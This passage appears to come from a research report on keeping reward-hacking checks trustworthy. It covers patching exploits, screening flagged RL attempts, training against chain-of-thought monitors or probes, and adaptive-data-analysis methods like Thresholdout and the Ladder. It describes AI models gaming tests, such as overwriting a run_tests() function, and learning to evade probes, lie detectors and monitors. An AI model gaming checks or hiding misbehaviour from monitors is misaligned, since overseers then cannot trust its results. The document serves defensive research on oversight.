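MacDermott's 50% depends on a fairly good test and on a reasonable share of ideas working. If only 1% of ideas work and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a pass raises the chance that the model is aligned to about 2%. He also grants that developers rarely draw ideas at random. They use earlier scores to choose the next idea and try to push the score as high as possible. He thinks real validation is still much closer to random redrawing than to gradient descent, and that in practice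 it causes much less overfitting than training does.

Critics replied that the ideas on a team's list are not independent, because they come from the same people, share the same assumptions, and mostly produce similar models. Suppose, for example, that there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy, in which case half of the ideas work, and an 80% chance that it is hard and none of them do. On average, 10% of ideas still work, and a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if alignment is hard and the team keeps trying, a misaligned model will eventually pass. If alignment is easy, the first model to pass is aligned 90% of the time, so the overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. If five models fail before the sixth passes, the chance that the sixth is aligned is only about 6%, because the five failures are evidence that alignment is hard.

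Another reply is that training on a test can change both terms in Bayes' rule. It may weaken the likelihood ratio, as MacDermott says, but it may also raise the share of models that are aligned, particularly if it begins before a model can fake a pass. Suppose 10% of models are aligned and training on the test reduces the likelihood ratio from 9 to 3. A model that passes is still 50% likely to be aligned if the same training raises the share of aligned models to 25%, since odds of 1 to 3 multiplied by 3 are even. If the ratio falls to 1, which makes the test useless, the share has to reach 50%. Neither strategy is better in general, so the team has to estimate both the ratio and the share.

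The strategy is also expensive. In MacDermott's example only 18% of models pass, so a team needs between five and six complete training runs on average. A laboratory that can afford only one large run cannot follow it. The same critic suggests using a trusted test on cheap trial runs to identify bad training ideas, then doing the expensive run with the best idea. This may be the better use of a limited budget, but later ideas would then depend on earlier results, a dependence that MacDermott's calculation excludes.

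### Patching lies between the two

Patching, like discarding failed models, takes no gradient from the check. But it also resembles training on the check, because each failure changes the next model's training conditions in a way that makes that particular failure less likely. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the effect.

Suppose that the training environment contains ten possible exploits, and the check can detect six of them. Each trained agent behaves as intended with probability 0.3. Otherwise it uses one of the remaining exploits, chosen at random. The check never makes a mistake about the six exploits it can detect, and it never flags the other four. Whenever it flags an exploit, the team removes that exploit from the environment and trains a new agent. After k patches, ten − k exploits remain, and four of them are undetectable. An agent therefore gets a clean result with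 probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 4 / (10 − k)

and the probability that an agent with a clean result behaves as intended is 0.3 divided by this number.

| Patches so far | Exploits left | Of these, detectable | Chance of a clean result | Chance that a clean result is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 58% | 52% |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 61% | 49% |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 70% | 43% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 86% | 35% |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 30% |

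Clean results become more common as the team patches, but the share of agents that behave as intended is 30% in every row. The patches have only removed the cases in which a bad agent would fail the check. The likelihood ratio of a clean result after k patches is (10 − k) / 4, so it falls from 2.5 to 1 over six patches. Every agent then passes, and a clean result is no evidence that an agent behaves as intended. A team that discards each flagged agent and draws another independently, without patching, stays in the top row, where 52% of the agents that pass behave as intended.

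The loss is small for a team that needs few patches. If the team stops at its first clean result, that result has about a 50% chance of being genuine, averaged over all the ways the loop can go. The team usually stops before making a second patch. The bad rows of the table matter for a team that keeps the patched environment and trains successive generations of agents in it. Once the team has patched every exploit the check can detect, each new agent passes at the first attempt.

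The model's most important assumption is that agents deprived of an exploit are no more likely to work honestly. Suppose instead that some of them do, and the rest turn to an undetectable exploit. After six patches, a clean result is then more trustworthy than it was at the start if more than about 52% of the agents deprived of an exploit work honestly. If all of them do, 72% of all agents work honestly. How many switch to honest work probably depends on whether the agent can solve the tasks at all. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that, in an environment with a known loophole and no countermeasures, all training runs on hard programming problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% of runs on easier problems. This gives the company a reason to patch tasks within the agent's ability and to consider removing those far beyond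 it.

### Why discarding flagged attempts can fail

Discarding whole training runs is expensive, so a team might discard individual attempts instead. During reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each problem. In a method called screening, the team drops the attempts that a monitor flags, so they don't contribute to the reward-based update. This looks like MacDermott's safer strategy on a smaller scale, because the model never receives a penalty that it could learn to avoid.

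Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda, who made that comparison, tested screening with a perfect monitor. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems that mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the answer. If the model wrote a function with that name, its version replaced the real one, so the model could give itself a pass. Each solution that passed earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned half a point. The researchers could label every attempt exactly, and they dropped every one they classed as a reward hack. Reward hacking still took over in four of ten training runs.

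This happened because an attempt counted as a reward hack only if it replaced the test function, passed its own version and failed the real tests. Attempts that replaced the function but also solved the problem correctly stayed in training with full reward. Attempts that replaced the function but failed even their own test also stayed. In one run that the researchers examined, these two groups made up most of the attempts that survived screening. Training therefore kept strengthening the habit of replacing the test function, even though it never used a successful hack. Penalizing successful hacks would have discouraged the habit, but screening only removed them.

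MacDermott's argument does not cover this case. Discarding a whole run works because the next run starts afresh. With screening, the same model keeps learning from the attempts that survive, so successive attempts are not independent. The result also shows that exact labels can still leave a blind spot if the definition behind them is too narrow. In other environments, the researchers deliberately paired screening with a monitor that flagged many innocent attempts, so that it would also catch near-misses.

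Most penalised runs still ended in reward hacking when the monitor was realistic, meaning either a probe or a language model acting as a judge. The researchers compared these with artificial monitors, made by flipping a share of the true labels at random. A monitor with 90% accuracy and random errors did at least as well as the realistic ones, because its mistakes had no pattern for the model to learn. Under such a monitor with a 3-point penalty, they calculated that a hack earns about 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, given that honest attempts succeed about 35% of the time and 10% of the correct ones are penalised by mistake. The model therefore learns to work honestly. A realistic monitor may be just as accurate at first, but the model can find the kinds of hack that it misses.

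With probes, screening had one clear advantage over penalties. Penalised models shifted their internal representations so that the probe stopped firing. Screened models did not, although they still found hacks that the probe had missed from the start. With judges, screening brought no benefit. Heavier penalties suppressed more hacking, but they also trained the model more strongly to satisfy the monitor. The heaviest penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and worth up to twice the reward for a correct answer. In 40% of runs with that penalty, the model ended up giving only wrong answers. These results come from one small model and loopholes that the researchers could define exactly, and the researchers warn that hacks in real deployments will be more varied and harder to label.

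### Which checks to train on and which to reserve

Because training on a check can make it useless, a team with several checks has to decide which to use in training. Much of the debate in 2026 concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the blogger thezvi, takes the strictest position, that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the method that produced it or on any technique they use to inspect that method. Developers use the inspection technique to find misbehaviour. Training on it teaches the model to hide that misbehaviour, so developers can no longer detect it when they most need to.

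Neel Nanda disagrees. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes him arguing that all training optimises a proxy for what developers want. He sees no basic reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on a model's internal activations, and thinks experiments should settle the question. He is more worried about retraining a probe every hundred steps or so, which could leave the model without any representations that a probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, developers can probably train a new one afterwards for evaluation.

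The experiments with Wong and Engels give some support to training on one probe and evaluating with another. Penalising the model with a probe on one layer shifted the representations strongly in that layer and less in a nearby one, while probes on an earlier layer and two later ones kept their signal. This evidence comes from a single environment. Later sections cover how well a monitor holds up when nobody trained against it.

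Bronson Schoen replied to Nanda that everything depends on keeping a detector out of training. If developers train directly against a model's internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the obvious possibility is that the model has learned to conceal it. They can rule this out only with a trusted, uncompromised detector. Schoen also expects laboratories to adopt any useful technique until someone proves that it causes concealment, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that model internals offer more than one detector. If simple linear probes fail, more complex ones may still work, and a probe for one concept can keep working when a probe for another fails.

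The essay takes a middle position. It recommends training on several different checks and reserving others, and says the approach depends on how far the failures of the reserved checks overlap with those of the checks used in training. As evidence that training on checks need not teach evasion, it cites work by the research group FAR on lie detectors in preference learning. When the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, the models lied less than 25% of the time, but when it caught fewer than about 70%, they learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. The essay also suggests a gentler way to use a detection. Instead of penalising the behaviour directly, developers can describe it in words, extract a general principle and train the model to follow that principle, in the hope that it will also cover hidden forms of the behaviour.

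Daniel Kokotajlo favours not training on the chain of thought. He thinks training on outcomes alone produces a good deal of reward hacking, but that this is tolerable, with some caveats about very capable models, because the hacking is visible in the model's reasoning. He warns against rewarding the reasoning and the outcome together. A comment on the essay argues more broadly that the desired behaviour developers can observe in training is only a stand-in for desired behaviour in the high-stakes situations that matter. The commenter concludes that developers need at least one test that they never train on, and that they must not train on anything similar either. Otherwise they cannot make a decent case that the model has not learned to fool the test. The commenter considers the chain of thought the best candidate and would like to have several such tests.

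The essay partly agrees, but argues that it may be hard to get a model to reason well in high-stakes situations if developers never train on anything close to that reasoning. This is a fair objection about what to train for, but it does not give developers another way to tell whether the training worked. For that reason alone, the company should keep at least one check out of training, and that check should work on a different principle from the ones it trains on.

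Keeping a check untouched also takes care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes incidents in which Anthropic accidentally exposed its models' chains of thought to training. Redwood argues that, as a result, developers may fail to notice intentional misbehaviour, or may mistake it for an accident because the reasoning looks innocent. Later models can inherit the problem if developers use affected models to start off their reasoning. Redwood adds that Anthropic did not rely much on reading chains of thought for the claims in its risk report, so protecting them had not been a priority.

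The debate is mostly about gradients, but the worked model suggests that keeping a check out of training isn't enough. If the company reads its reserved check after each run and patches the exploits it finds, the check loses its value the same way as in the table, but more slowly than if the company trained on it.

### What to do after a detection

When the check flags an exploit, the company can fix the general cause, fix the particular exploit, or discard the run. Each choice affects how much the company can trust the next clean result.

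Fixing the general cause of an exploit prevents a whole class of cheating instead of one trick. The company could run the tests in a separate process that the agent's code cannot touch, which would stop early exits, falsified reports and other tampering that nobody has thought of yet. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures exploits by language-model agents that use tools, found that a set of such measures together cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the task completion rate stayed at about 83%. Stronger boundaries around the evaluation had the largest individual effect, followed by restrictions on file access, and the combination did better than any one measure. The 0.8% includes only exploits that the benchmark could detect.

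Broad fixes are better for later readings because they can remove undetectable exploits as well as detectable ones. In the worked model, suppose a single broad fix removes five exploits, half of each kind, leaving three detectable and two undetectable. A clean result is then still genuine 52% of the time, whereas patching five detectable exploits separately would have lowered that figure to 35%. If the broad fix also leads some agents to do the work honestly, the figure rises above 52%. The company should therefore use a flagged program as a clue to the underlying weakness, and fix that weakness even when a narrower patch would pass the check.

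Fixing the particular exploit is quicker, and sometimes it is all the company can do before the next run. The company should at least confirm that the patch works. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) recommends running the repaired test on the exploit itself instead of trusting a language model's opinion that the test would block it. It also recommends running the test on a known correct solution and counting an error or a skipped test as a failure. These precautions show whether the patch blocks the exploit and accepts that solution, but not which exploit the agent will try next. If the company records every patch and the reading that prompted it, others can later judge how far down the table it has gone.

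Penalising the exploit that the company's check already detects could push the agent towards the lookup table, which the check misses. A clean result would then be weak evidence that the agent had stopped cheating. Penalties worked in the arithmetic-puzzle experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, but they were based on the true answer and so had no blind spot for the model to learn. They kept reward hacking below 20% and preserved the model's ability to solve the puzzles. The effect carried over to ordinary programming problems, where higher penalties cut one model's hacking rate from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another. Removing every cheating solution from the training data before reinforcement learning gave similar results, and this requires the true answer only once, for a fixed set of examples.

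Discarding the run costs the most and does the least damage to the check. The next clean result keeps its full value if the new run is independent. Changing the random seed or slightly adjusting the learning rate does not make it independent, because the agent will face the same environment and probably find the same exploits. The company should choose a new training method, and should not base that choice on the details of the flagged programs. It should also report how many runs it discarded, because a pass after five failures can be much weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt, as in the example of easy and hard alignment.

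## Limiting what each use of the check reveals

A company that acts on the results of its check will learn something about the hidden tasks, but it can control how much it learns each time. Adaptive data analysis is the field that studies this problem. An analysis is adaptive when someone asks a series of questions about one sample and lets each question depend on the earlier answers. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, contrasts this with the ideal case, where the analyst draws a fresh sample for every question.

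In the running example, a typical question is how often the latest version of the agent exploits tasks like the 500 hidden ones. Most of the theory concerns questions of this form, where each case gets a value between 0 and 1 and the answer is the average. The theory places no limits on how the analyst chooses the questions, so its guarantees hold even if the analyst is trying to overfit.

### Overfitting a hidden set through its scores

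Suppose the company has 500 saved programs, half of them exploits, and wants a monitor that can tell which are which. It hides the labels. Anyone may submit a list of 500 guesses and learn what share of them is right. Someone who has never read a program can get a high score as follows:

1. Submit many lists of coin flips and note each score.
2. Keep every list that scores above 50%, and reverse every guess in the lists that score below 50%.
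3. For each program, take a majority vote of all the lists.

A random list gets about 250 guesses right, give or take 11. After the reversals, the lists score about 51.8% on average, slightly better than chance on these labels, and the vote combines their small advantages. With k lists and n labels, the vote is right on a share of about Φ(√(2k/(πn))) of the programs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 64% after 100 lists and 79% after 500. On new programs, the same procedure would do no better than chance.

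Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a version of the attack that discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them. They tested it on 12,000 random labels, of which a simulated competition leaderboard used 4,000, and the attacker did not need to know which ones. The final vote scored much better on the leaderboard than on the other 8,000 labels, where its score stayed near 50%. Rounding the scores is a weak defence because, in theory, the attack still works when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. For 500 labels, that is 4.5 percentage points.

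The company's researchers presumably don't attack their own check, but ordinary methods can have the same effect. Smith describes an analyst who measures how well each of many features predicts a label, then combines the ones that beat chance by vote. On random data, the reported accuracy is 55% when the number of questions is a tenth of the number of cases, and 67% when they are equal. Dwork and colleagues simulated a more careful analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases and 10,000 random attributes. This analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could really do better than 50%.

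Very precise answers can be even worse. In an extreme example from Smith, the last digits of one answer encode the entire data set. The analyst then asks for the average of a function that equals 1 for every case in the data and 0 for every other case, so the sample average is 1 while the true average is close to 0.

### How many cases adaptive questions need

Smith's survey gives the number of cases needed to answer k questions with an error of at most α. The table leaves out constant factors, so it shows only how the numbers grow.

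| Questions and answers | Cases needed | Growth when k rises from 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance, exact averages | log k / α² | 2 times |
| Adaptive questions, exact averages | k / α² | 100 times |
| Adaptive questions, a separate part of the data for each | k log k / α² | 200 times |
| Adaptive questions, averages with random noise added | √k / α² | 10 times |

At a fixed accuracy, answering k questions takes a sample of order log k if the analyst fixes the questions in advance, and of order √k if the questions are adaptive and the answers include suitable noise. The noise makes each answer slightly worse, but it improves accuracy overall by hiding details of the sample that would have made later questions misleading.

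Hardt and Ullman, and later Steinke and Ullman, proved that in general no method can work with fewer than about √k cases. One method needs only about log k cases, but it requires a limited set of possible cases and its running time grows with the size of that set, so it would be impractical for programming tasks.

The number of rounds can matter more than the number of questions. If k questions come in r rounds, and each round depends only on the answers from earlier rounds, a different method needs about r log k / α² cases. Suppose the company patches its agent five times and checks 20 checkpoints after each patch, which makes 100 questions in five rounds. Checking one more checkpoint within a round increases the number of cases needed much less than adding another round of patching.

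These growth rates are not very informative for a sample of 500. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that the proven bounds for noisy answers are tighter than those for simple splitting only when both the data set and the number of rounds are large. For five adaptive questions on 500 tasks, at 95% confidence, their own improved bound gives a margin of about 42 points. Splitting the tasks into five groups of 100 and using one group per question gives about 16 points.

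### Why differential privacy limits overfitting

The noisy methods rely on differential privacy, a concept that computer scientists developed to protect individuals whose records are in a database. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets x and x′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ

If ε is 0.05 and δ is 0, replacing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.05. Someone who sees the output can therefore learn very little about any single record.

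Differential privacy also limits overfitting. If the check's answers are differentially private, swapping one of the company's 500 hidden tasks for a new one would barely change the team's chance of ending up with any particular agent. On average, the agent must therefore do about as well on the hidden task as on the new one. This is true of each of the 500 tasks, so the agent's score on the hidden set must be close to its score on unused tasks of the same kind. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) established this connection.

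Two other properties make differential privacy suitable for adaptive work. An analyst who only sees private answers can process them in any way without making them less private. The privacy loss also adds up slowly, with ε growing by a factor of about √k after k questions, which is where the √k in the sample size comes from.

### Thresholdout

Thresholdout is the best-known way of turning this idea into a reusable holdout. Dwork and colleagues designed it for an analyst who has a training set to explore freely and a holdout set that only the algorithm can read. Before starting, the analyst chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. The algorithm then works as follows:

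1. Add random noise to T, so that nobody knows the exact threshold.
2. When a question arrives, stop answering if the budget is used up.
3. Otherwise, compute the average on the training set and the average on the holdout set. Compare the gap between them with the noisy threshold, adding new noise for this question.
4. If the gap is below the threshold, answer with the training-set average.
5. If the gap is above the threshold, answer with the holdout average plus noise, reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for the threshold.

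In step 4, the analyst learns only that the two averages roughly agree, because the analyst could already compute the training-set average. The answers in step 5, given when the analyst's result has failed to hold up, reveal more about the holdout set, so only they use up the budget. The noise on the threshold keeps the analyst from using many slightly different questions to find the exact point where the answer changes.

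The number of holdout cases required grows with the logarithm of the total number of questions, but roughly with the square root of the budget. An analyst who seldom overfits can therefore ask a very large number of questions. In the experiment with random attributes, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting and gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

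Thresholdout needs a training-set estimate of the quantity that the hidden tasks measure, which is the exploit rate under the stricter test. The score of the company's agent on its training tasks cannot serve as that estimate, because the training reward counts an exploit as a success. The natural substitute is the exploit rate on the development set.

The guarantee does not require this estimate to come from a data set. A monitor could estimate the exploit rate with little compute, although a poor estimate would use up the budget quickly. Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version, which would suit the company because it could use budget only when there are more exploits on the hidden tasks than on the development set.

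500 tasks are far too few for the proven guarantee to apply. By the paper's formulas, the company would need about 1.3 million hidden tasks for 95% confidence with 50 questions, a 10-point margin and a budget of one disagreement. Dwork and colleagues say the constants in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they set the threshold and noise lower in their own experiment. The company could sensibly do the same, but it would not have the guarantee.

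Rogers and colleagues later developed a more practical related method called Guess and Check. The analyst submits an estimate with a margin of error, and the method checks both against the holdout set. A wrong guess widens the margins the method can offer later, but a correct one has little effect on them. The analyst can obtain guesses by any means, including ones without proven guarantees. In the researchers' experiments, Guess and Check improved on the best worst-case bounds by orders of magnitude, and it beat simple data splitting even at modest sample sizes.

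### The Ladder

A competition organiser has a simpler problem than the analyst in Thresholdout, because a leaderboard only needs an accurate score for the best entry so far. Blum and Hardt used this to design the Ladder, a leaderboard algorithm for competitions such as those on Kaggle.

The organiser chooses a step size, for example one percentage point. When a participant submits an entry, the Ladder compares its error rate on the hidden labels with the participant's previous best. If the new error rate is lower by more than the step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, it publishes the previous best again, and the participant learns only that the new entry did not improve by more than the step.

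An error rate can't fall below zero, so with a step of one point it can improve by a full step at most about 100 times, no matter how many entries the participant submits. All the other answers repeat a number the participant already has. For k submissions and n hidden labels, the Ladder's worst-case error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with √k. The Ladder avoids the general √k limit because it does not estimate the score of every entry.

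Blum and Hardt also built a version without a step size to choose. It compares the new entry with the best one so far, case by case, and requires an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference. This is a fairly lenient test, roughly at the 15% significance level, and they call it a heuristic. It held up well against the voting attack, even after they adapted the attack to use only the entries that had improved the score. Each improvement makes the next lucky one less likely, so the number of improvements grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams in a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the rankings were very close to the originals.

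The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant has. Separate teams inside the company would cause the same problem if each had its own Ladder on the same hidden tasks and they told each other what they learned, so they should all use a single Ladder.

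The original Ladder is not much use to the company either, because with 500 tasks and 50 submissions, its published bound gives a margin of about 40 points even with the best step size.

### One bit per submission

Bertran and colleagues removed the score altogether. In their version, the team submits a model and learns only whether it beat the best so far. The person running the check limits the number of submissions and the number of improvements in advance, and ends the search when it reaches either limit.

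Suppose the limits are 50 submissions and seven improvements. The team then learns only a string of up to 50 yes-or-no answers about the hidden tasks. Its other inputs, such as the training tasks, the development set and random seeds, are independent of the hidden tasks. Once those inputs are fixed, the string of answers determines every model the team submits.

Before anyone draws the hidden tasks, one could in principle give the team every possible string of check results and list the models it would build in response. The model from the real search must be on this list. Because the list is fixed before the tasks are drawn, Hoeffding's bound applies to each model on it, and the union bound covers them all.

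What remains is to count the strings. The first answer is always yes, because there is no earlier model to beat. To specify the j-th improvement, it is enough to say which of the other 49 submissions were the remaining j − 1 improvements. With T submissions allowed, the number of possibilities is

N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If K is the maximum number of improvements and δ the permitted chance of failure, each improvement gets an equal share, δ/K. The margin at the j-th improvement is then

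ε_j = √( ln(2 N_j K / δ) / 2n )

Bertran and colleagues used 5,000 cases, 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 95% confidence. At the first improvement, N is 1 and the margin is about 2.4 points. At the seventh, N is about 14 million, but the margin is only about 4.7 points because it depends on the logarithm of N. These margins hold for all the improvements together, so whoever runs the check can reveal the score of every improvement once the search is over.

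The company must fix both limits before it starts, because the guarantee fails if it looks at the answers first and then chooses the limits that give the narrowest margin. The proof also works for any rule that gives a yes-or-no answer, so the company can require a clear improvement, as the Ladder does. This would be wise because, if 20 models are equally good and their errors are independent, about 3.6 of them on average will set a new record by luck alone, which would exhaust a limit of three improvements.

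A later section reports how well research agents search with so little feedback.

### The Generic Holdout

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, apply the same principle to scientific research. A scientist explores one part of the data freely and proposes hypotheses. The scientist then learns only whether each hypothesis passes on the holdout set, not how close it came. The process ends after a small number of hypotheses pass, and the scientist can use a further holdout set to estimate their strength.

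A failed test reveals very little about the holdout set here. A scientist could, in theory, assume that every hypothesis will fail and write down the whole series of hypotheses in advance. Until one passes, the real answers lead to exactly that series. The scientist can therefore use the holdout set to reject a number of false hypotheses that is exponential in its size. Thresholdout limits how many times a hypothesis can fail to hold up, so it would reach its limit much sooner if most of the scientist's ideas were bad.

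Nakkiran and Błasiok see the method as an alternative to preregistration, in which scientists commit to their hypotheses before collecting any data. Preregistration is statistically sound but doesn't let scientists explore the data first. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that journals could keep the holdout data and return the verdicts.

Dwork and colleagues had already described the reverse of this method, called SparseValidate, which uses up the budget only when a result fails. It suits an analyst who expects nearly everything to pass. The company should choose between the two based on which answer it expects less often, because the rare answer reveals most of the information.

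### What the company can do with 500 hidden tasks

Suppose the company draws 500 new hidden tasks and gives them to someone outside the training team, who runs the stricter test and returns only yes-or-no answers. The table compares several rules at 95% confidence. The margin comes from the formula above, calculated at the last improvement or pass that the rule allows. The final column uses a tighter method from Bertran and colleagues for yes-or-no outcomes, which helps when the rate is far from 50%.

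| Hidden tasks | Rule | Margin, in points | Highest true exploit rate if the measured rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | One model, one reading | 6.1 | 8.1% |
| 500 | Pass or fail, up to 50 models, stop at first pass | 8.7 | 9.7% |
| 500 | One-bit, 20 submissions, 3 improvements | 10.0 | 10.6% |
| 500 | One-bit, 50 submissions, 7 improvements | 14.9 | 14.1% |
| 5,000 | One-bit, 50 submissions, 7 improvements | 4.7 | 7.3% |

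The limits that worked well with 5,000 cases are too loose for 500. After seven improvements, a measured exploit rate of 5% would be compatible with a true rate of 14%, which is worse than the company's starting rate of 10%. This budget is therefore unusable in practice for an agent that cheats on one task in ten.

With 20 submissions and three improvements, the check can establish large gains but not modest ones. Suppose the first model's measured rate is 10% and the third improvement's is 5%. The first model's true rate could be as low as 6.4% and the later model's as high as 10.6%, so the company could not claim progress. If the later model's measured rate were about 2%, the ranges would no longer overlap.

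The pass-or-fail rule looks like the best choice for a release decision. The company could test up to 50 versions, asking of each whether it exploits 5% of the hidden tasks or fewer, and stop at the first yes. Every answer before that is no, so the list has only 50 possible models, and a pass shows that the true rate is below about 9.7%. If the company instead accepts only an agent with no exploits on the 500 tasks, a pass shows that the true rate is below about 1.5%. But a good agent may fail this stricter standard by bad luck, and the team won't know how close it came.

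Whichever rule it chooses, the company should do most of its work on the development set. A one-bit answer doesn't reveal which programs the check flagged, so the team needs to find and patch exploits on the development tasks, and submit a version to the hidden tasks only when it believes the version is clearly better.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these methods assume that the hidden tasks reveal information only through the permitted answers. If a researcher reads the flagged programs, the list of possible models becomes far longer than the formula assumes. Bertran and colleagues enforced the restriction in software rather than relying on instructions to the agents. They also point out that a language model may have seen the hidden cases during its original training. The company should therefore write new tasks or collect tasks that appeared after the model's training data ended.

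Even with no leaks, the guarantees cover only sampling error, not exploits that the check cannot detect. If a version of the agent switches from exiting early to using the lookup table, the check reports an improvement, and that one bit is enough for the team to keep the version with the undetected exploit.

The guarantees also do not carry over from the hidden tasks, which are programming problems with visible tests, to other kinds of work. If customers ask the agent to change large existing programs that have few tests, it will have different opportunities to cheat, and a narrow margin for the hidden tasks doesn't show how often it will cheat on that work. To measure that, the company has to sample the work customers actually give the agent and find a trusted way to judge the results.

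## How much overfitting ordinary reuse causes

Most teams are not trying to overfit their checks, so their errors are probably much smaller than the guaranteed margins. To find out how much smaller, researchers have taken models scored on tests that people reused for years and scored them again on fresh data.

### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Few data sets have been reused as much as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs. Most ImageNet papers report on models developed and tested on the same 50,000 images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both, using the original sources and labelling instructions, and reran models from about a decade of research. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on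 the new ImageNet one.

Chance could explain only about one point of the drop, given the size of the new sets. The rest could have come from years of reuse inflating the old scores, or from systematic differences between the old and new images despite the researchers' care. To separate the two, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Newer models were the product of more tuning on the old test set, so if reuse had inflated their scores, they should have lost part of their lead on the new images. Their lead grew instead, with each extra point of accuracy on the old images corresponding to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

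Their leading explanation for the drop is a difference in the images. For each candidate ImageNet photo, they recorded what share of paid workers agreed that it showed the named object. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average when they matched this share to that of the original images, but rose by 2.1 points when they used the photos with the highest agreement. All the photos had correct labels and came from the same website, so a seemingly minor choice about which ones to include moved the scores by about 14 points.

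The comparison can't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount. Detecting it would require a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first and kept hidden for years. The researchers knew of none for these benchmarks.

### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions come closer to that design. Participants can check their entries against a public leaderboard as they work, but a separate private test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in over one hundred competitions and, somewhat to their surprise, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In the photo-quality competition that Blum and Hardt replayed, the 50 leading entries generally did slightly worse on the public data than on the private data, the reverse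 of overfitting. Blum and Hardt attributed this to chance.

One exception was a competition to detect the Higgs boson in physics data, which nearly 2,000 people entered. The team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, which peaked sharply at settings where the private score did not. *MLE-bench* (2024) reports that Kaggle entries sometimes overfit the public leaderboard, so its benchmark ranks agents against the private one. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots several competitions with large gaps between public and private scores, though a gap alone does not show whether reuse caused it.

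A private set can also be too small to show whether an entry has overfit the public set. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a leaderboard for search systems with 5,793 public queries and a private set of 45. The top public entry ranked third or fourth on average on the private queries, depending on the metric. With so few private queries, the drop in rank could be due to overfitting or chance.

### Why ordinary reuse does so little harm

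One reason is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models and counted two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. The average pair agreed on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Models from a single hyperparameter search also agreed closely. When two models agree on nearly every image, luck can't make their scores differ much. An agreement of 85% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between the models' errors, which cuts the selection bias by more than a third under the earlier formula for correlated checkpoints. By accounting for similarity, Mania and colleagues could guarantee a one-point margin of error for about four times as many models, provided nobody adapts the models to earlier scores.

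Blum and Hardt offer a different explanation, that researchers mostly respond to convincing improvements over the previous best. Ignoring small gains has much the same effect as using the Ladder, because most of the luck in the scores never influences the next model. Recht and colleagues considered both this explanation and the possibility that standard training methods produce only a limited range of models, and found little in their data to favour either.

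Reuse may also cause less overfitting because successful training methods are usually short to describe. Even after a researcher has consulted a benchmark hundreds of times, the resulting method is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a learning rate, with little room for the peculiarities of particular test examples. In 2021 Arora and Zhang proposed estimating overfitting from the length of the description an expert would need to rebuild the model, if that expert knew the field but had seen no results from the test set. Bertran and colleagues tested the idea on AI research agents, which suit this test because a new agent knows nothing about the previous one's work.

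### Rebuilding a model from a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues used agents based on the language model Claude Opus on eight tasks, covering two tabular data sets, sentence sentiment, image classification on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, image generation, language modelling, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. In each task, an agent called the explorer wrote training code, trained a model, received its validation score and tried again, up to several hundred times. The researchers kept every model that set a new best score and call these models checkpoints, although each comes from a separate training run.

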